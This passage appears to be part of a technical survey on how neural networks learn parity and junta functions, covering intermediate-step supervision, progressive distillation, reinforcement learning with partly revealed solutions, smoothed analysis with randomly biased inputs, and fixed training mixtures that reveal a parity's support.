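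After about 1,000 of the teacher's 8,000 steps, its predictions depended most on the immediate neighbours of the missing word. Later it used longer stretches of text. The checkpoint at 1,000 steps was also the most useful one for the student. Progressive distillation mainly helped the student learn faster. Its accuracy gain over one-shot distillation shrank from 7.8% after 2,000 steps to 4.8% after 4,000 and 2.0% after 8,000. On the hardest of three grammars, it was 0.3% behind by 8,000 steps.

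They then trained BERT models on Wikipedia and books, with 12 heads per layer in the teacher and 4 in the student. After further training on six standard language tasks, the students averaged 86.2 with progressive distillation and 85.3 with either one-shot distillation or no teacher. The teacher averaged 87.7. Progressive distillation gave the best student on all six tasks, though by only 0.1 points on two of them.

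With GPT-2 models, which predict the next word, the advantage shrank as training counted errors on more words in each string. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that predicting every word may already provide a strong curriculum, but leave this for later work.

### A parity as a tree of two-bit products

A trainer who knows S can help more directly by supplying the calculation's intermediate results. For example, if the label is the parity of positions 1, 4, 6, 7, 10, 11, 13 and 16 in a 16-bit input, it can be computed in seven steps by multiplying the support bits in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs until one value remains.

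| Level | Step | Example values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁₇ = x₁x₄ | (+1)(−1) | −1 |
| 1 | x₁₈ = x₆x₇ | (−1)(−1) | +1 |
| 1 | x₁₉ = x₁₀x₁₁ | (+1)(+1) | +1 |
| 1 | x₂₀ = x₁₃x₁₆ | (−1)(+1) | −1 |
| 2 | x₂₁ = x₁₇x₁₈ | (−1)(+1) | −1 |
| 2 | x₂₂ = x₁₉x₂₀ | (+1)(−1) | −1 |
| 3 | x₂₃ = x₂₁x₂₂ | (−1)(−1) | +1 |

A learner that sees only the label has 12,870 possible supports of eight bits out of 16 to consider. A learner that also sees the values of all seven steps can identify each step separately by finding the two earlier values whose product it is. There are 120 pairs to check for the first step, 231 for the last, and 1,211 across all seven. The gap widens quickly with size. For 32 support bits out of 64, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ supports but fewer than 140,000 pairs to check across all 31 steps.

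*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gave the first proof that neural networks can use such steps to learn something they otherwise could not. The paper studies a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state. The sequence consists of the input bits followed by the step values. During training, the network receives the correct earlier steps when it predicts the next one, a practice called teacher forcing. At test time, it uses its own predictions instead.

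For a parity over half of the input bits, the network size, the number of examples and the number of updates are all polynomial in d. Errors can accumulate at test time, but the final error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of 31 steps is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, the answer is wrong on at most 3.1%. Without the steps, full gradient descent needs exponentially many updates, though Wies and colleagues note that this does not hold for every version of SGD.

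The positive result extends to any function computable in polynomial time. A circuit of simple logic gates can compute any such function, and each gate's output can serve as a step that depends on only a few earlier values. The same network can therefore learn the function when it receives all the gate values during training. Gaussian elimination can learn parities from clean labels without any steps. Stronger examples of the steps' benefit are functions that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from the labels alone.

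Wies and colleagues also tested Transformers the size of the original BERT-base model on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. On 32 bits, a model trained without intermediate steps had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates, while one trained with them learned the task easily.

### How a Transformer finds each pair

Kim and Suzuki (2024) extended the result to Transformers in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. In chain of thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their model has one layer and, for each step, one adjustable weight per earlier position. It converts these weights into shares that add up to 1, averages the earlier values in those proportions, and applies a fixed function φ to the average.

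They choose φ so that φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. If the model gives equal shares to two bits a and b and none to the rest, the average is 0 when the bits differ and ±1 when they agree, so φ((a + b)/2) = ab. The model can multiply two bits before any training, so it only has to learn which two to multiply.

Each step is a parity of two bits, so neither bit alone correlates with it. The gradient can still distinguish these two bits from the others because φ behaves like a square near zero, so the gradient includes products of pairs of bits. For x₁₇ in the example above, the product x₁₇x₁x₄ is +1 on every input, while x₁₇ times any other pair of distinct input bits averages zero. With somewhat more than d² examples, the random errors in these averages are small enough to identify the correct pair. A single gradient update with teacher forcing then shifts nearly all the attention to the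 correct pair at every step.

Kim and Suzuki prove a lower bound for training without the steps that covers finite datasets. With d^(11+ε) examples and equally precise gradients, training on the final label needs more than about d^(ε/4) updates, compared with a single update when the steps are included. For ε = 4, the bound is about d updates on d¹⁵ examples. The gap becomes exponential only when the number of examples is also exponential. The lower bound assumes that the support contains a fixed share of the input bits, so it doesn't apply to sparse parities.

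Without teacher forcing, later steps build on earlier outputs that are still wrong. Before training, the attention averages over all the bits, the average is close to zero, and φ turns it into a value close to −1 whatever the input. Kim and Suzuki detect this by also running the model on unlabelled random inputs. If a step outputs nearly −1 on all of them, a filter sets the steps at later levels to zero. The model then learns one level of the tree per update and needs log₂ k updates, or five for 32 support bits. Kim and Suzuki also round the weights to whole numbers after each update in this proof.

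Their experiments used 64 input bits, 100,000 examples and ordinary small updates. The outcomes were as follows.

| What the model trained on | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final label only | failed | failed | failed |
| Steps, using its own earlier outputs | learned | failed | failed |
| Steps, using its own earlier outputs, with the filter | learned | learned | learned |
| Steps, with teacher forcing | learned | learned | learned |

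The model in the second row reduced its error on the early steps but never got the last step right for the larger parities. A product provides no useful training signal until both of its factors are correct.

All of these models have to write out the steps at test time too, though work from 2026 removes them gradually during training. The steps also provide most of the information needed to find S. With 100 input bits, there are only 4,950 pairs, so a simple program could identify the two bits behind any first-level step by trying every pair. Whoever produced the training data had to know both S and how its bits were paired.

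### When easier inputs make the steps harder to learn

Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025), in *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*, found that easier inputs and intermediate steps can work against each other. They trained Kim and Suzuki's model on a mixture of uniform inputs and inputs whose support bits all agree, as in Daniely and Malach's construction. The target distribution remained uniform.

Without intermediate steps, a one-layer Transformer with a suitable φ learns the parity from this mixture in one update. With intermediate steps, each input whose support bits agree weakens the training signal. If the support bits agree in every training input, training always fails.

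In the 16-bit example, when all eight support bits are equal, the product of any two is +1, so every step has the value +1. The first step is x₁x₄, but x₆x₇ and x₁x₁₀ have the same value on these inputs. The model can therefore tell which bits belong to S, but not how to pair them. If it picks the wrong pairs, it uses some bits twice and leaves others out, and its answer on uniform inputs is wrong.

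In a mixture, x₁₇ times the correct pair is still always +1. The average of x₁₇ times a wrong pair of support bits rises from zero to the share of agreeing inputs. With 80% agreeing inputs, the difference between the averages for the correct pair and a wrong pair falls from 1 to 0.2.

A similar calculation suggests a milder version of the problem for independent bits with a common bias μ, a case Yin and colleagues don't analyse. The product of x₁x₄ with x₁x₁₀ is x₄x₁₀, which averages μ². At μ = 0.5, the wrong pair scores 0.25 and the correct one scores 1. At μ = 0.98, the wrong pair scores 0.96. Strong bias helps a network find S from the final label but makes it harder to distinguish one two-bit product from another.

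Yin and colleagues also examined wrong steps in the training data. With uniform inputs, flipping half the values of a single step makes training fail. Since there are k − 1 steps, they put the tolerance at 1/(2(k − 1)) of all step values, or 0.8% for k = 64. This limit applies when all the errors are in one step. Their condition depends on how often the product of a step and its two factors is wrong. If errors fall independently on all the steps at any rate below one half, the product is wrong less than half the time, so in theory training still succeeds when d is large enough.

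The theorem holds only for values of d far larger than anyone can test. In experiments with 128 bits and k = 64, even 40% wrong values in the first two steps raised the error substantially, although the theorem allows this for large d. Uniform inputs gave the lowest error in all seven tested patterns of wrong steps except that one. The theory covers only one task and one way of dividing it into steps, so a different division might work better with agreeing inputs.

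### Completing partly revealed solutions

With teacher forcing, the model sees every correct step during training, while with reinforcement learning it may see none and is rewarded when the answers it generates are right. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) studies an intermediate method in which the model sees the first part of a correct solution and has to complete it.

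They designed a task called the chain of parities. The input is a string of L random bits. For each input bit x_i, the model outputs two bits, y_i and z_i. It may choose y_i freely, but z_i has to satisfy

z_i = z_(i−1) · y_i · x_i, with z₀ = +1.

If the input begins +1, −1 and the model outputs −1 for both y₁ and y₂, then z₁ and z₂ must both be −1. Because each z depends on the one before, a mistake in one carries into the next. With L = 16, a model that guesses every bit gets the whole output right with probability 2⁻¹⁶, or about once in 65,000 attempts.

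Reward alone therefore gives the model almost nothing to learn from. Training on complete solutions is also difficult when there are few of them, because each step after the first is a degree-3 parity over unknown positions. Since 47 input and output bits precede the last z, the d^(k−1) rule gives an estimate of about 2,200 examples, ignoring constants, whereas Amani and colleagues supplied 1,024.

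If the model sees the first 15 steps and only has to produce y₁₆ and z₁₆, a guess is right half the time, so rewards are frequent. The model also tries both values of y₁₆ on the same input and can learn from the rewards that changing y₁₆ changes the correct z₁₆. With one of the three relevant bits known, finding the other two is a parity problem of degree 2, which takes a number of examples roughly proportional to L. Once the model can complete the last step, the trainer hides the last two, and so on back to the beginning. Amani and colleagues describe this argument as simplified because the exact amount of training needed depends on the model.

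Their algorithm, AdaBack, chooses how much of the solution to reveal separately for each training example. The model sees more of the solution next time if its average reward on that example is below a threshold, and less if it is above. They applied this to Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, after ordinary training on the 1,024 solutions had taught it the format. The model learned the full task in under 700 iterations. With standard reinforcement learning from the same starting point, the reward stayed at 0.1, the reward for an answer of the right length with wrong contents.

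An earlier method, R3, also reveals partial solutions, but it mixes all the cut-off points together from the start. On the same task, its reward reached only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations. This fits the earlier finding that order can matter for a fixed set of examples, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order because AdaBack also adjusts to the model's progress on each example.

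Amani and colleagues then used AdaBack on mathematics problems with written solutions. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the 1B model solved. GSM8k consists of school-level word problems, MATH is harder, and each problem in the last row combines two GSM8k problems.

| Problems | Reward only | Solutions first, then reward | AdaBack | Solutions first, then AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
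| GSM8k | 7.9 | 36.7 | 39.2 | 43.2 |
| MATH | 6.4 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Two GSM8k problems joined | 0.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 11.3 |

The second column is the fairer comparison for AdaBack, because the model trained only on rewards never sees the written solutions. AdaBack's gains over that column are modest, and R3 scored slightly higher than AdaBack on GSM8k, at 41.5%. AdaBack also did not improve some models that could already solve nearly all the training problems after a few hundred iterations of standard reinforcement learning. Those models were already earning frequent rewards without seeing any part of the solution.

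## How many input distributions make parities easy, 2008 to 2025

Unlike intermediate steps, biased inputs might arise without a trainer, because the bits in real data are seldom exactly balanced. If most input distributions make parities easy, uniform inputs are a hard exception that would rarely occur in practice. Since 2008, theorists have studied whether most distributions do so by choosing the means of the bits at random. Almost any choice of means reveals the support S in principle, but the signal is usually strong enough to use only when the degree k is small.

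### A random change to the means

Kalai and Teng (2008), in *Decision trees are PAC-learnable from most product distributions*, applied smoothed analysis to the problem. Teng and Daniel Spielman had developed it to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation, is usually fast though specially built problems make it very slow. They showed that small random changes to the numbers in any such problem make it easy with high probability.

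In Kalai and Teng's version, an adversary picks the target function and a mean for every input bit. Each mean then shifts by a random amount between −c and c. The learner receives examples with independent bits that have these shifted means, and its accuracy is measured on the same distribution. It must succeed with high probability over the shifts.

The targets are decision trees, which check one bit at a time. Each bit's value determines which bit the tree checks next, until it reaches a labeled leaf. A parity of k bits needs a tree with 2^k leaves, so trees with d leaves include the parities of log₂ d bits. Kalai and Teng proved that for any constant c, however small, an algorithm learns every tree in time polynomial in d and the number of leaves. No polynomial-time algorithm was known for such trees on uniform inputs. They concluded that assuming uniform inputs might not simplify learning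 problems as much as theorists had hoped.

The shifts still must not shrink as d grows. In their main example, each bit takes one of its values with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, a bias of at most 0.02. They note that inputs with probabilities within 1/√d of one half would probably be as hard as uniform inputs. The whole range from 0.49 to 0.51 is that close to one half unless there are more than 10,000 input bits.

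### Why random means reveal the relevant bits

If each bit x_i has its own mean μ_i, the covariance formula for a common bias becomes

If i is in S, Cov(x_i, χ_S) equals (1 − μ_i²) times the product of the means of the other k − 1 variables in S. Otherwise, it is 0.

This is zero for a support bit only if another support bit has a mean of exactly zero, or if the bit itself never varies.

For other juntas, a polynomial g replaces the product. Any function can be written as x_i·g + h, where g and h do not involve x_i. The covariance of x_i with the label is then (1 − μ_i²) times the value of g at the means. If x_i is relevant, g is not zero everywhere. This polynomial underlies Mossel and colleagues' 2003 remark that almost every choice of means works, though the remark gave no lower bound on the size of the covariance.

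The earlier example of a function that fails at a common bias of 1/3 shows why such a bound matters. Its label is −1 when exactly one of three bits is −1. For the first bit,

g = (−1 + μ₂ + μ₃ + 3μ₂μ₃)/4,

which is zero when both means are 1/3 and along a curve through that point. With μ₁ still at 1/3, moving the other two means to 0.4 gives a covariance of 0.062. Moving them to 0.35 and 0.30 gives only −0.008. A random shift almost certainly leaves the curve, but it may not go far.

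Kalai and Teng bounded the probability that the means land close to the curve where g is zero. Suppose g is a polynomial of degree m, and one of its degree-m terms has a coefficient with absolute value at least 1. If the means are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability that g is within ε of zero is at most 2^m·√ε.

The proof varies one mean at a time. With the other means fixed, g has the form aμ₁ + b, and the values of μ₁ that bring it within ε of zero form an interval whose width depends only on a. Setting b to zero centres the interval at zero, where as much of it as possible fits between −1 and 1, so this cannot lower the probability that g is within ε of zero. Repeating the step for each mean leaves a single product, the polynomial for a parity, as the worst case. Parities are therefore the hardest targets for this method among those with the same leading coefficient.

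A large tree may use all d bits, so finding the relevant ones is not enough to learn it. Kalai and Teng therefore expand the target in products of the deviations x_i − μ_i, as in the earlier expansion of a biased parity. Their algorithm builds these products one bit at a time and keeps those that correlate clearly with the label. This works because the random means, with high probability, give the target a staircase, meaning that whenever a product has a large coefficient, so does every product of fewer of its factors.

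Kalai, Samorodnitsky and Teng (2009), in *Learning and smoothed analysis*, used the same kind of random means for two harder problems: learning DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs, and finding a good decision tree when no tree fits the labels exactly. Earlier algorithms for both problems needed the learner to choose its own inputs. In a separate model, Kalai and colleagues gave a single symmetric, non-uniform distribution that makes trees of depth about log d learnable in polynomial time.

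### Greedy decision trees

ID3, a common algorithm for building decision trees, picks the bit that best separates the two labels, splits the examples by that bit's value, and repeats the process on each part. When the target is a parity and the inputs are uniform, no single bit separates the labels at all, so ID3 may keep splitting on irrelevant bits.

Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach (2019), in *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions*, proved that this failure occurs only for inputs close to uniform. For parities the means need not be random. ID3 learns any parity of up to log d bits perfectly from polynomially many examples if every bit has a bias of at least some fixed size, in either direction, and none is nearly constant. The first split is the hardest, because after it each part of the data contains a parity of one fewer bit and the covariance has one fewer factor.

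The bound on the number of examples is very loose. For k = 5 and biases between 0.5 and 0.8 in size, it exceeds 10²⁵, while the covariance formula suggests about 2,000 in the worst case.

For other juntas of up to log d bits, Brutzkus and colleagues needed random shifts, because a fixed choice of means can make a covariance zero. They conjectured that the result extends from juntas to all trees of depth log d, and asked whether gradient descent can learn juntas in the same setting.

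Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting*, disproved the conjecture. In their construction, a few address bits select one of many memory bits as the label, and each address bit is the parity of many other input bits. The input bits in these parities covary so weakly with the label that ID3 splits on the memory bits first, although those are of little use without the address. It therefore builds a tree exponentially deeper than necessary.

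This happens for any independent bits that are not too close to constant, so random shifts do not help. But Kalai and Teng's algorithm can still learn these trees from shifted inputs, so the failure comes from choosing bits greedily. Even when a parity's signal is present in the data, a greedy choice can miss it by favoring stronger signals that are less useful.

### Gradient descent with random means

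In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) showed that gradient descent can efficiently learn functions of k of the d input bits when k is a constant and the bits' means are random. The target can be any such function, including real-valued ones such as sums of parities. Each bit's mean is drawn uniformly between −η and η, where η is at most 3/4. The means are drawn once and are the same for all examples.

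The first step is to show that every relevant bit is likely to have a useful covariance with the target. The covariance divided by the bit's standard deviation is smaller than ε·η^(k−1)·√I with probability at most of order ε^(1/k). Here I is the bit's influence, which measures how much the target depends on the bit under uniform inputs and equals 1 for every support bit of a parity. The proof gives the weaker exponent 1/(k+1), but this mismatch is harmless because the factor 1 − μ_i² is at least 7/16 in the permitted range. It can therefore be left out of the polynomial, which would give an exponent of 1/(k−1).

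Like the algorithm in Cornacchia and Mossel's two-stage proof, this one takes a single gradient step on the hidden layer and then trains the output layer, but it uses the same biased inputs in both stages. The gradient step uses a version of the covariance loss equal to the negative product of the target and the output, each with its average subtracted. A batch of about d² examples keeps the random error in each hidden weight below 1/(d log d). The algorithm then redraws the neurons' offsets at random and trains the output layer with a convex loss.

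When all bits have the same bias, this kind of step gives all the support bits of a parity the same weight. Equal weights are enough to compute a parity but, as with Abbe and colleagues' sums of parities, not most other functions. Choosing the bits' means at random gives them different weights. For example, if a parity has three support bits with means 0.5, 0.6 and −0.4, their covariances with the label are −0.180, −0.128 and 0.252. Using these covariances as weights gives a different sum for each of the eight combinations of bit values.

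| Bits x₁, x₂, x₃ | Weighted sum | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1 | −0.560 | −1 |
| +1, −1, −1 | −0.304 | +1 |
| −1, +1, −1 | −0.200 | +1 |
| +1, +1, +1 | −0.056 | +1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | 0.056 | −1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 0.200 | −1 |
| −1, +1, +1 | 0.304 | −1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | 0.560 | +1 |

Neurons that switch on between these sums can together produce any eight outputs, so the same construction works for every function of k bits. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that the sums are far enough apart with high probability.

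The theorem requires batches of about d² examples, on the order of d/(ε·η^(k+1)) neurons and 1/(ε⁴·η^(2k+2)) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The power of d is the same for every target, whereas on uniform inputs it can be as high as k − 1. The numbers of neurons and steps still grow exponentially with k. For η = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the number of steps is about 41 million at k = 5 and 4 × 10¹⁶ at k = 20. If η shrinks as d grows, the advantage over uniform inputs gradually disappears.

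The theorem also requires the target to be fixed before the means are drawn. Cornacchia and colleagues point out that for any given means, some targets remain hard, such as the product of the deviations x_i − μ_i over k bits, which is uncorrelated with each individual bit. When all the means are zero, the inputs are uniform and this product is a parity. Uniform inputs are therefore exceptional in making parities hard, but any other choice of means also leaves some targets hard.

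The theorem measures error on the biased inputs, as the other smoothed results do. Moderately biased inputs are much closer to uniform than the heavily biased inputs of two-stage training. With η = 0.5, every combination of five support bits is at least 1/32 as likely as under uniform inputs, so all of them still appear in training.

Cornacchia and colleagues trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on the target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆. They trained all layers together by SGD on squared error, with batches of 64 and ten runs per setting. On 50 uniform bits, the network quickly learned x₁ and then stalled. As η rose through 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.5, the plateaus gradually disappeared. As the input length d increased from 50 to 175 bits, training time grew more slowly when η was larger. These results fit the theory, but the target is easier than a single parity of degree 6, because each term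 adds at most three new bits.

The paper also covers Gaussian inputs with a target that depends on a single direction in the input space. When the function of that direction is known, the algorithm resembles the two-stage curriculum for parities. It trains on inputs with a random shift until the network has roughly found the direction, then switches to unshifted inputs. About d·log² d examples are enough for a broad class of functions, but the guaranteed probability of success is just under one half because a random start points the wrong way half the time.

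### Bits that depend on one another

All these results for bits assume independent bits. When the bits are dependent, an irrelevant one can covary with the label. Suppose x₁ is in S and x₉ is not, but x₉ equals x₁ in a random 90% of examples. Then x₉'s covariance with the label is 80% of x₁'s, and a learner that selects bits by covariance will probably include both.

Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025), in *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, solved this problem for a large family of distributions. In a Markov random field, a graph links each bit to its neighbours, and each bit is independent of all the others once its neighbours' values are fixed. Their algorithm therefore compares only examples in which a bit's neighbours have the same values. Among examples with x₁ = +1, any remaining variation in x₉ is unrelated to the label, so x₉ and the label have zero covariance. Among examples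 with x₉ = +1, x₁ still varies and can affect the label.

The algorithm repeats this test for every bit and every combination of its neighbours' values. It keeps a bit if any combination gives a clear covariance, then finds the function of the kept bits that best fits the labels.

An adversary may choose the distribution, including the links between bits. The random change then makes one value of each bit slightly more or less likely, by a factor between 1 − σ and 1 + σ, without changing how the bits interact. With probability at least 1 − γ, a given relevant bit has a covariance of at least

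γ²·(σe^(−λ)/16)^(k+2)

in one of its groups, where λ limits how strongly the other bits can influence any single bit.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time if k and the number of neighbours per bit are at most of order log d, and σ and λ are constants. It also requires the graph, though existing methods can recover it from unlabelled inputs. The labels must be an exact function of k bits. Work on noisy juntas from 2026 relaxes this condition in another setting. For k = 5, σ = 0.4, λ = 1 and γ = 0.1, the guaranteed covariance is only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the theorem establishes a growth rate but no practical bound on running time. The method is not gradient descent. Cornacchia and colleagues leave correlated inputs to future work.

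### How strong the signal is

When the input bits are independent, the strength of a support bit's signal, measured by its covariance with the label, is 1 − μ_i² times the product of the other k − 1 support means. If each mean is uniform between −1 and 1, the logarithm of its absolute value averages −1, so the product has a typical size of e^(−(k−1)). That is about 0.02 for k = 5 and 6 × 10⁻⁹ for k = 20. The factor 1 − μ_i² roughly halves these values.

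The same calculation for other ranges gives the following typical products.

| Range of the means | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 to 0.02 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| −1 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

When the means range from −1 to 1, each additional support bit multiplies the number of examples needed by about e², or 7.4. On uniform inputs with d = 100, each additional bit multiplies it by 100. Random means therefore reduce the rough number of examples from 100 million to 3,000 at k = 5. At k = 20, they reduce it from 10³⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁶, which is still far too many.

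With means between −0.02 and 0.02, as in Kalai and Teng's example, the typical signal is stronger than on uniform inputs only if d is above about 18,500.

Individual draws vary widely around these typical values. Kalai and Teng give a formula for the probability that the product of m uniform means is at most ε in size, but leave out the factorials. With four means and ε = 0.01, the printed version gives a probability above 1. The correct formula is

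ε·(1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(m−1)/(m−1)!), where L = ln(1/ε).

For k = 5 and d = 100, the product falls below 0.0001 in about 2% of draws, which leaves the parity about as hard as on uniform inputs. For k = 20, the product reaches 0.01 in only about one draw in two million. A few draws with unusually large means dominate the root mean square of the product at k = 20, which is 3 × 10⁻⁵, about 5,000 times the product's typical size.

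High-degree parities need input means close to 1 or −1 to be easy to learn. With means between 0.8 and 1, a typical support bit of a degree-20 parity has a covariance of about 0.024 with the label, which takes about 1,700 examples to detect. If the means are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability that all 20 support means have absolute values of at least 0.8 is about 10⁻¹⁴.

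## One fixed training mixture in place of ordered stages, 2026

Randomly chosen means usually give too weak a signal to reveal a high-degree parity, but a trainer who controls the training distribution can choose the means. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Medvedev and colleagues presented a mixture, half heavily biased and half uniform, that makes parities of any degree learnable. The mixture stays the same throughout training, so there is no schedule to design.

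They call the effect positive distribution shift, meaning that training on one distribution makes it easier for a network to do well on another. Both distributions have the same labeling function and differ only in their inputs. Engineers usually see such a mismatch as a nuisance, for example when they train a pedestrian detector on images from California and use it in New York. Medvedev and three co-authors introduced the term in 2025 for data mixed from several domains, where changing the proportions reduced the number of examples needed.

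For parities, a better training distribution mainly saves computation, by removing the search for S. It cannot save many examples, because a few dozen uniform examples with correct labels already contain enough information to identify S. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) makes a related point about functions of bits in general. A class of functions may be learnable from some training distribution but not when the training and test distributions are the same, even if the learner can adapt its method to the training distribution.

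### What the training distribution may depend on

Calling a problem easy with the right training distribution means little unless we specify what the person choosing the distribution may know. Medvedev and colleagues define three versions. Their abbreviations refer to PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard model in which the training and target distributions are the same.

| Version | What the training distribution may depend on | Example |
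|---|---|---|
| Target-dependent (f-PDS) | the target distribution and the target function | half uniform, half with all support bits equal |
| Deterministic (D-DS-PAC) | the target distribution and the class of functions | half uniform, half with one −1 bit on average |
| Randomised (R-DS-PAC) | the target distribution, the class and a random draw | half uniform, half with randomly drawn means |

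In the deterministic version, one training distribution has to work for every function in the class. In the randomised version, the trainer draws the distribution without knowing the target, and the guarantee is an average over the draws.

The target-dependent version makes every function with a polynomial-size circuit learnable. The proof encodes a description of the circuit in the training inputs. Half of the inputs come from the target distribution, and each of the others contains one entry of the circuit's wiring diagram. The first bits of such an input give the circuit's size and the entry's position, the next four give the entry's value, and a run of 1s marks the input as part of the description. A learner that collects every entry can rebuild the circuit without using any labels, so wrong labels do not prevent it from learning the function.

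Medvedev and colleagues do this by gradient descent on a specially built network, like Abbe and Sandon's, that imitates the decoding program. They call the result a form of "cheating", since nobody could construct such a distribution without already having the function. They leave open whether ordinary gradient descent on an ordinary network can learn every such function from some target-dependent distribution. An answer would help explain what makes training data good.

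Daniely and Malach's mixture, in which the support bits all agree in half of the inputs, also depends on the target. It reveals S through correlations in the data instead of a coded message, so a fairly normal network can use it. Medvedev and colleagues extend that result to noisy labels and any target distribution.

### A mixture that reveals any support

The main parity theorem is deterministic. In the biased half of the mixture, each bit is +1 with probability 1 − 1/d, so μ = 1 − 2/d and an input has one −1 bit on average. The other half is uniform, and neither half depends on S or k.

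Suppose a share η of the labels is wrong. For k of at least 2, the average of the label times x_i is

½(1 − 2η)(1 − 2/d)^(k−1) if i is in S, and ½(1 − 2η)(1 − 2/d)^(k+1) otherwise.

The factor ½ appears because the uniform half contributes nothing to either average. The difference between them is

Δ = ½(1 − 2η)(1 − 2/d)^(k−1) · (4/d − 4/d²).

Since k is at most d, the power of 1 − 2/d never falls much below e⁻², or 0.135, so Δ is of order 1/d for every degree. The random error in an average over m examples is about 1/√m, which drops below 1/d once m exceeds d². Estimating all d averages accurately at once adds a factor of log d. The theorem's sample size is therefore on the order of d² log d, multiplied by 1/(1 − 2η)² for the label noise. Computing the d averages takes about d³ log d operations.

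With d = 100 and clean labels, the rough count 1/Δ² is 3,000 examples at degree 5, 5,500 at degree 20 and 18,500 at degree 50. A trainer who knows that k = 5 could use μ = 0.816 and need only about 46 examples by the same count. The mixture needs more examples at low degree because it has to work for every degree.

The learner puts a bit in S if its average is above the midpoint between the smallest and largest of the d averages. This rule fails for the full parity, because all d averages then differ only by random error and the midpoint splits them arbitrarily. Comparing each bit's average with the average label would avoid the problem, because the average label, ½(1 − 2η)(1 − 2/d)^k, lies between the values for bits inside and outside S.

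Once the learner finds S, it outputs the exact parity, which is correct on every input. The theorem therefore holds for any target distribution, not just the uniform one. The proof doesn't need the uniform half of the mixture, which halves the signal. The uniform samples matter for a neural network, which has to learn the product of the support bits as well as find them.

### Training a network on the mixture

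Medvedev and colleagues prove a theorem about gradient descent that uses a modified training procedure and a different second half of the mixture. The network has one hidden layer of 4d + 6 ReLU neurons. Training starts with one large gradient step on the hidden layer, with a penalty that sets every weight below a threshold to zero. If the threshold lies between the averages for bits inside and outside S, only the weights on S remain nonzero. SGD then trains the output layer to compute the parity from the sum of the bits in S.

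The trainer has to place the threshold inside a gap that can be as small as order 1/d. The theorem allows the settings to depend on k, and the formula in the proof also contains the noise rate η. The cost is high. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on both examples and steps is

d⁹ / (ε³(1 − 2η)⁶),

where ε is the permitted error beyond the noise rate. For d = 50, d⁹ alone is about 2 × 10¹⁵.

The inputs that replace the uniform half have a Hamming weight chosen uniformly from 0 to d, with all inputs of that weight equally likely. The number of −1 bits in S then takes each value from 0 to k with probability 1/(k + 1). Under uniform inputs, the chance that all 25 support bits of a degree-25 parity are −1 is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so a network could get that case wrong with almost no effect on its average training loss. With uniformly chosen weights, every case is common enough that a small average error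 implies a small error on every input, which is how the theorem covers any target distribution.

The experiments used the original mixture and a much more ordinary training procedure. Medvedev and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons on a parity of degree 25 over 50 bits, with 0%, 2% or 5% of labels wrong. They trained both layers together by SGD on squared error, in batches of 64 fresh examples, for up to a million steps. The biased half of the mixture had μ = 0.96, which is 1 − 2/d for d = 50. They ran each setting five times and measured the error on uniform inputs.

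Training on the mixture reduced the error far more efficiently than training on uniform inputs alone. In a comparison of uniform inputs, biased inputs and the half-and-half mixture, only the mixture produced a network that worked on uniform inputs after a million steps.

The biased inputs fail for the same reason as in Cornacchia and Mossel's two-stage runs before the switch. They almost never have as many −1 bits in the support as uniform inputs do. The uniform half of the mixture supplies the missing cases, and the biased half supplies the signal that uniform inputs lack. For this parity, Δ is 0.015 with clean labels, so the rough count is 4,600 examples, or 72 batches. Even if sorting all 50 bits takes many times more, finding the support should take a small part of a million steps, so most of the training time probably goes into learning the product.

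This experiment is stronger evidence about ordinary training than the d⁹ theorem. It uses a parity of much higher degree than the degree 7 in Malach and colleagues' earlier experiments, and it includes label noise. But it tests only one dense parity size, so it doesn't show how training time grows with d when k is half of d. The experiments that varied d used a parity of degree 5 and a deeper network, and the mixture again needed far fewer examples than uniform inputs did.

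### Juntas

Medvedev and colleagues prove that one fixed training distribution also works for all juntas of k bits. Their learner uses about dk + 2^k statistical queries. Each query estimates the average of the label times some function of the input, with a tolerance of order (1 − 2η)/2^k, up to a factor of log k. The dependence on 2^k is unavoidable because a junta can assign any label to each of the 2^k combinations of its relevant bits.

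The training distribution is an equal mixture of k common biases between −1/2 and 1/2, similar to Arpe and Mossel's use of several biases. The covariance of a bit with the label at bias μ is (1 − 2η)(1 − μ²) times a polynomial in μ of degree at most k − 1. The polynomial's values at k different biases determine it, and the learner keeps the bit if the polynomial is not identically zero.

This test can miss a relevant bit. Suppose the label equals x₂ when x₁ is +1 and x₃ when x₁ is −1. If all bits have mean μ, the label has mean μ in both cases. The covariance of x₁ with the label is therefore zero for every μ, and the learner discards x₁.

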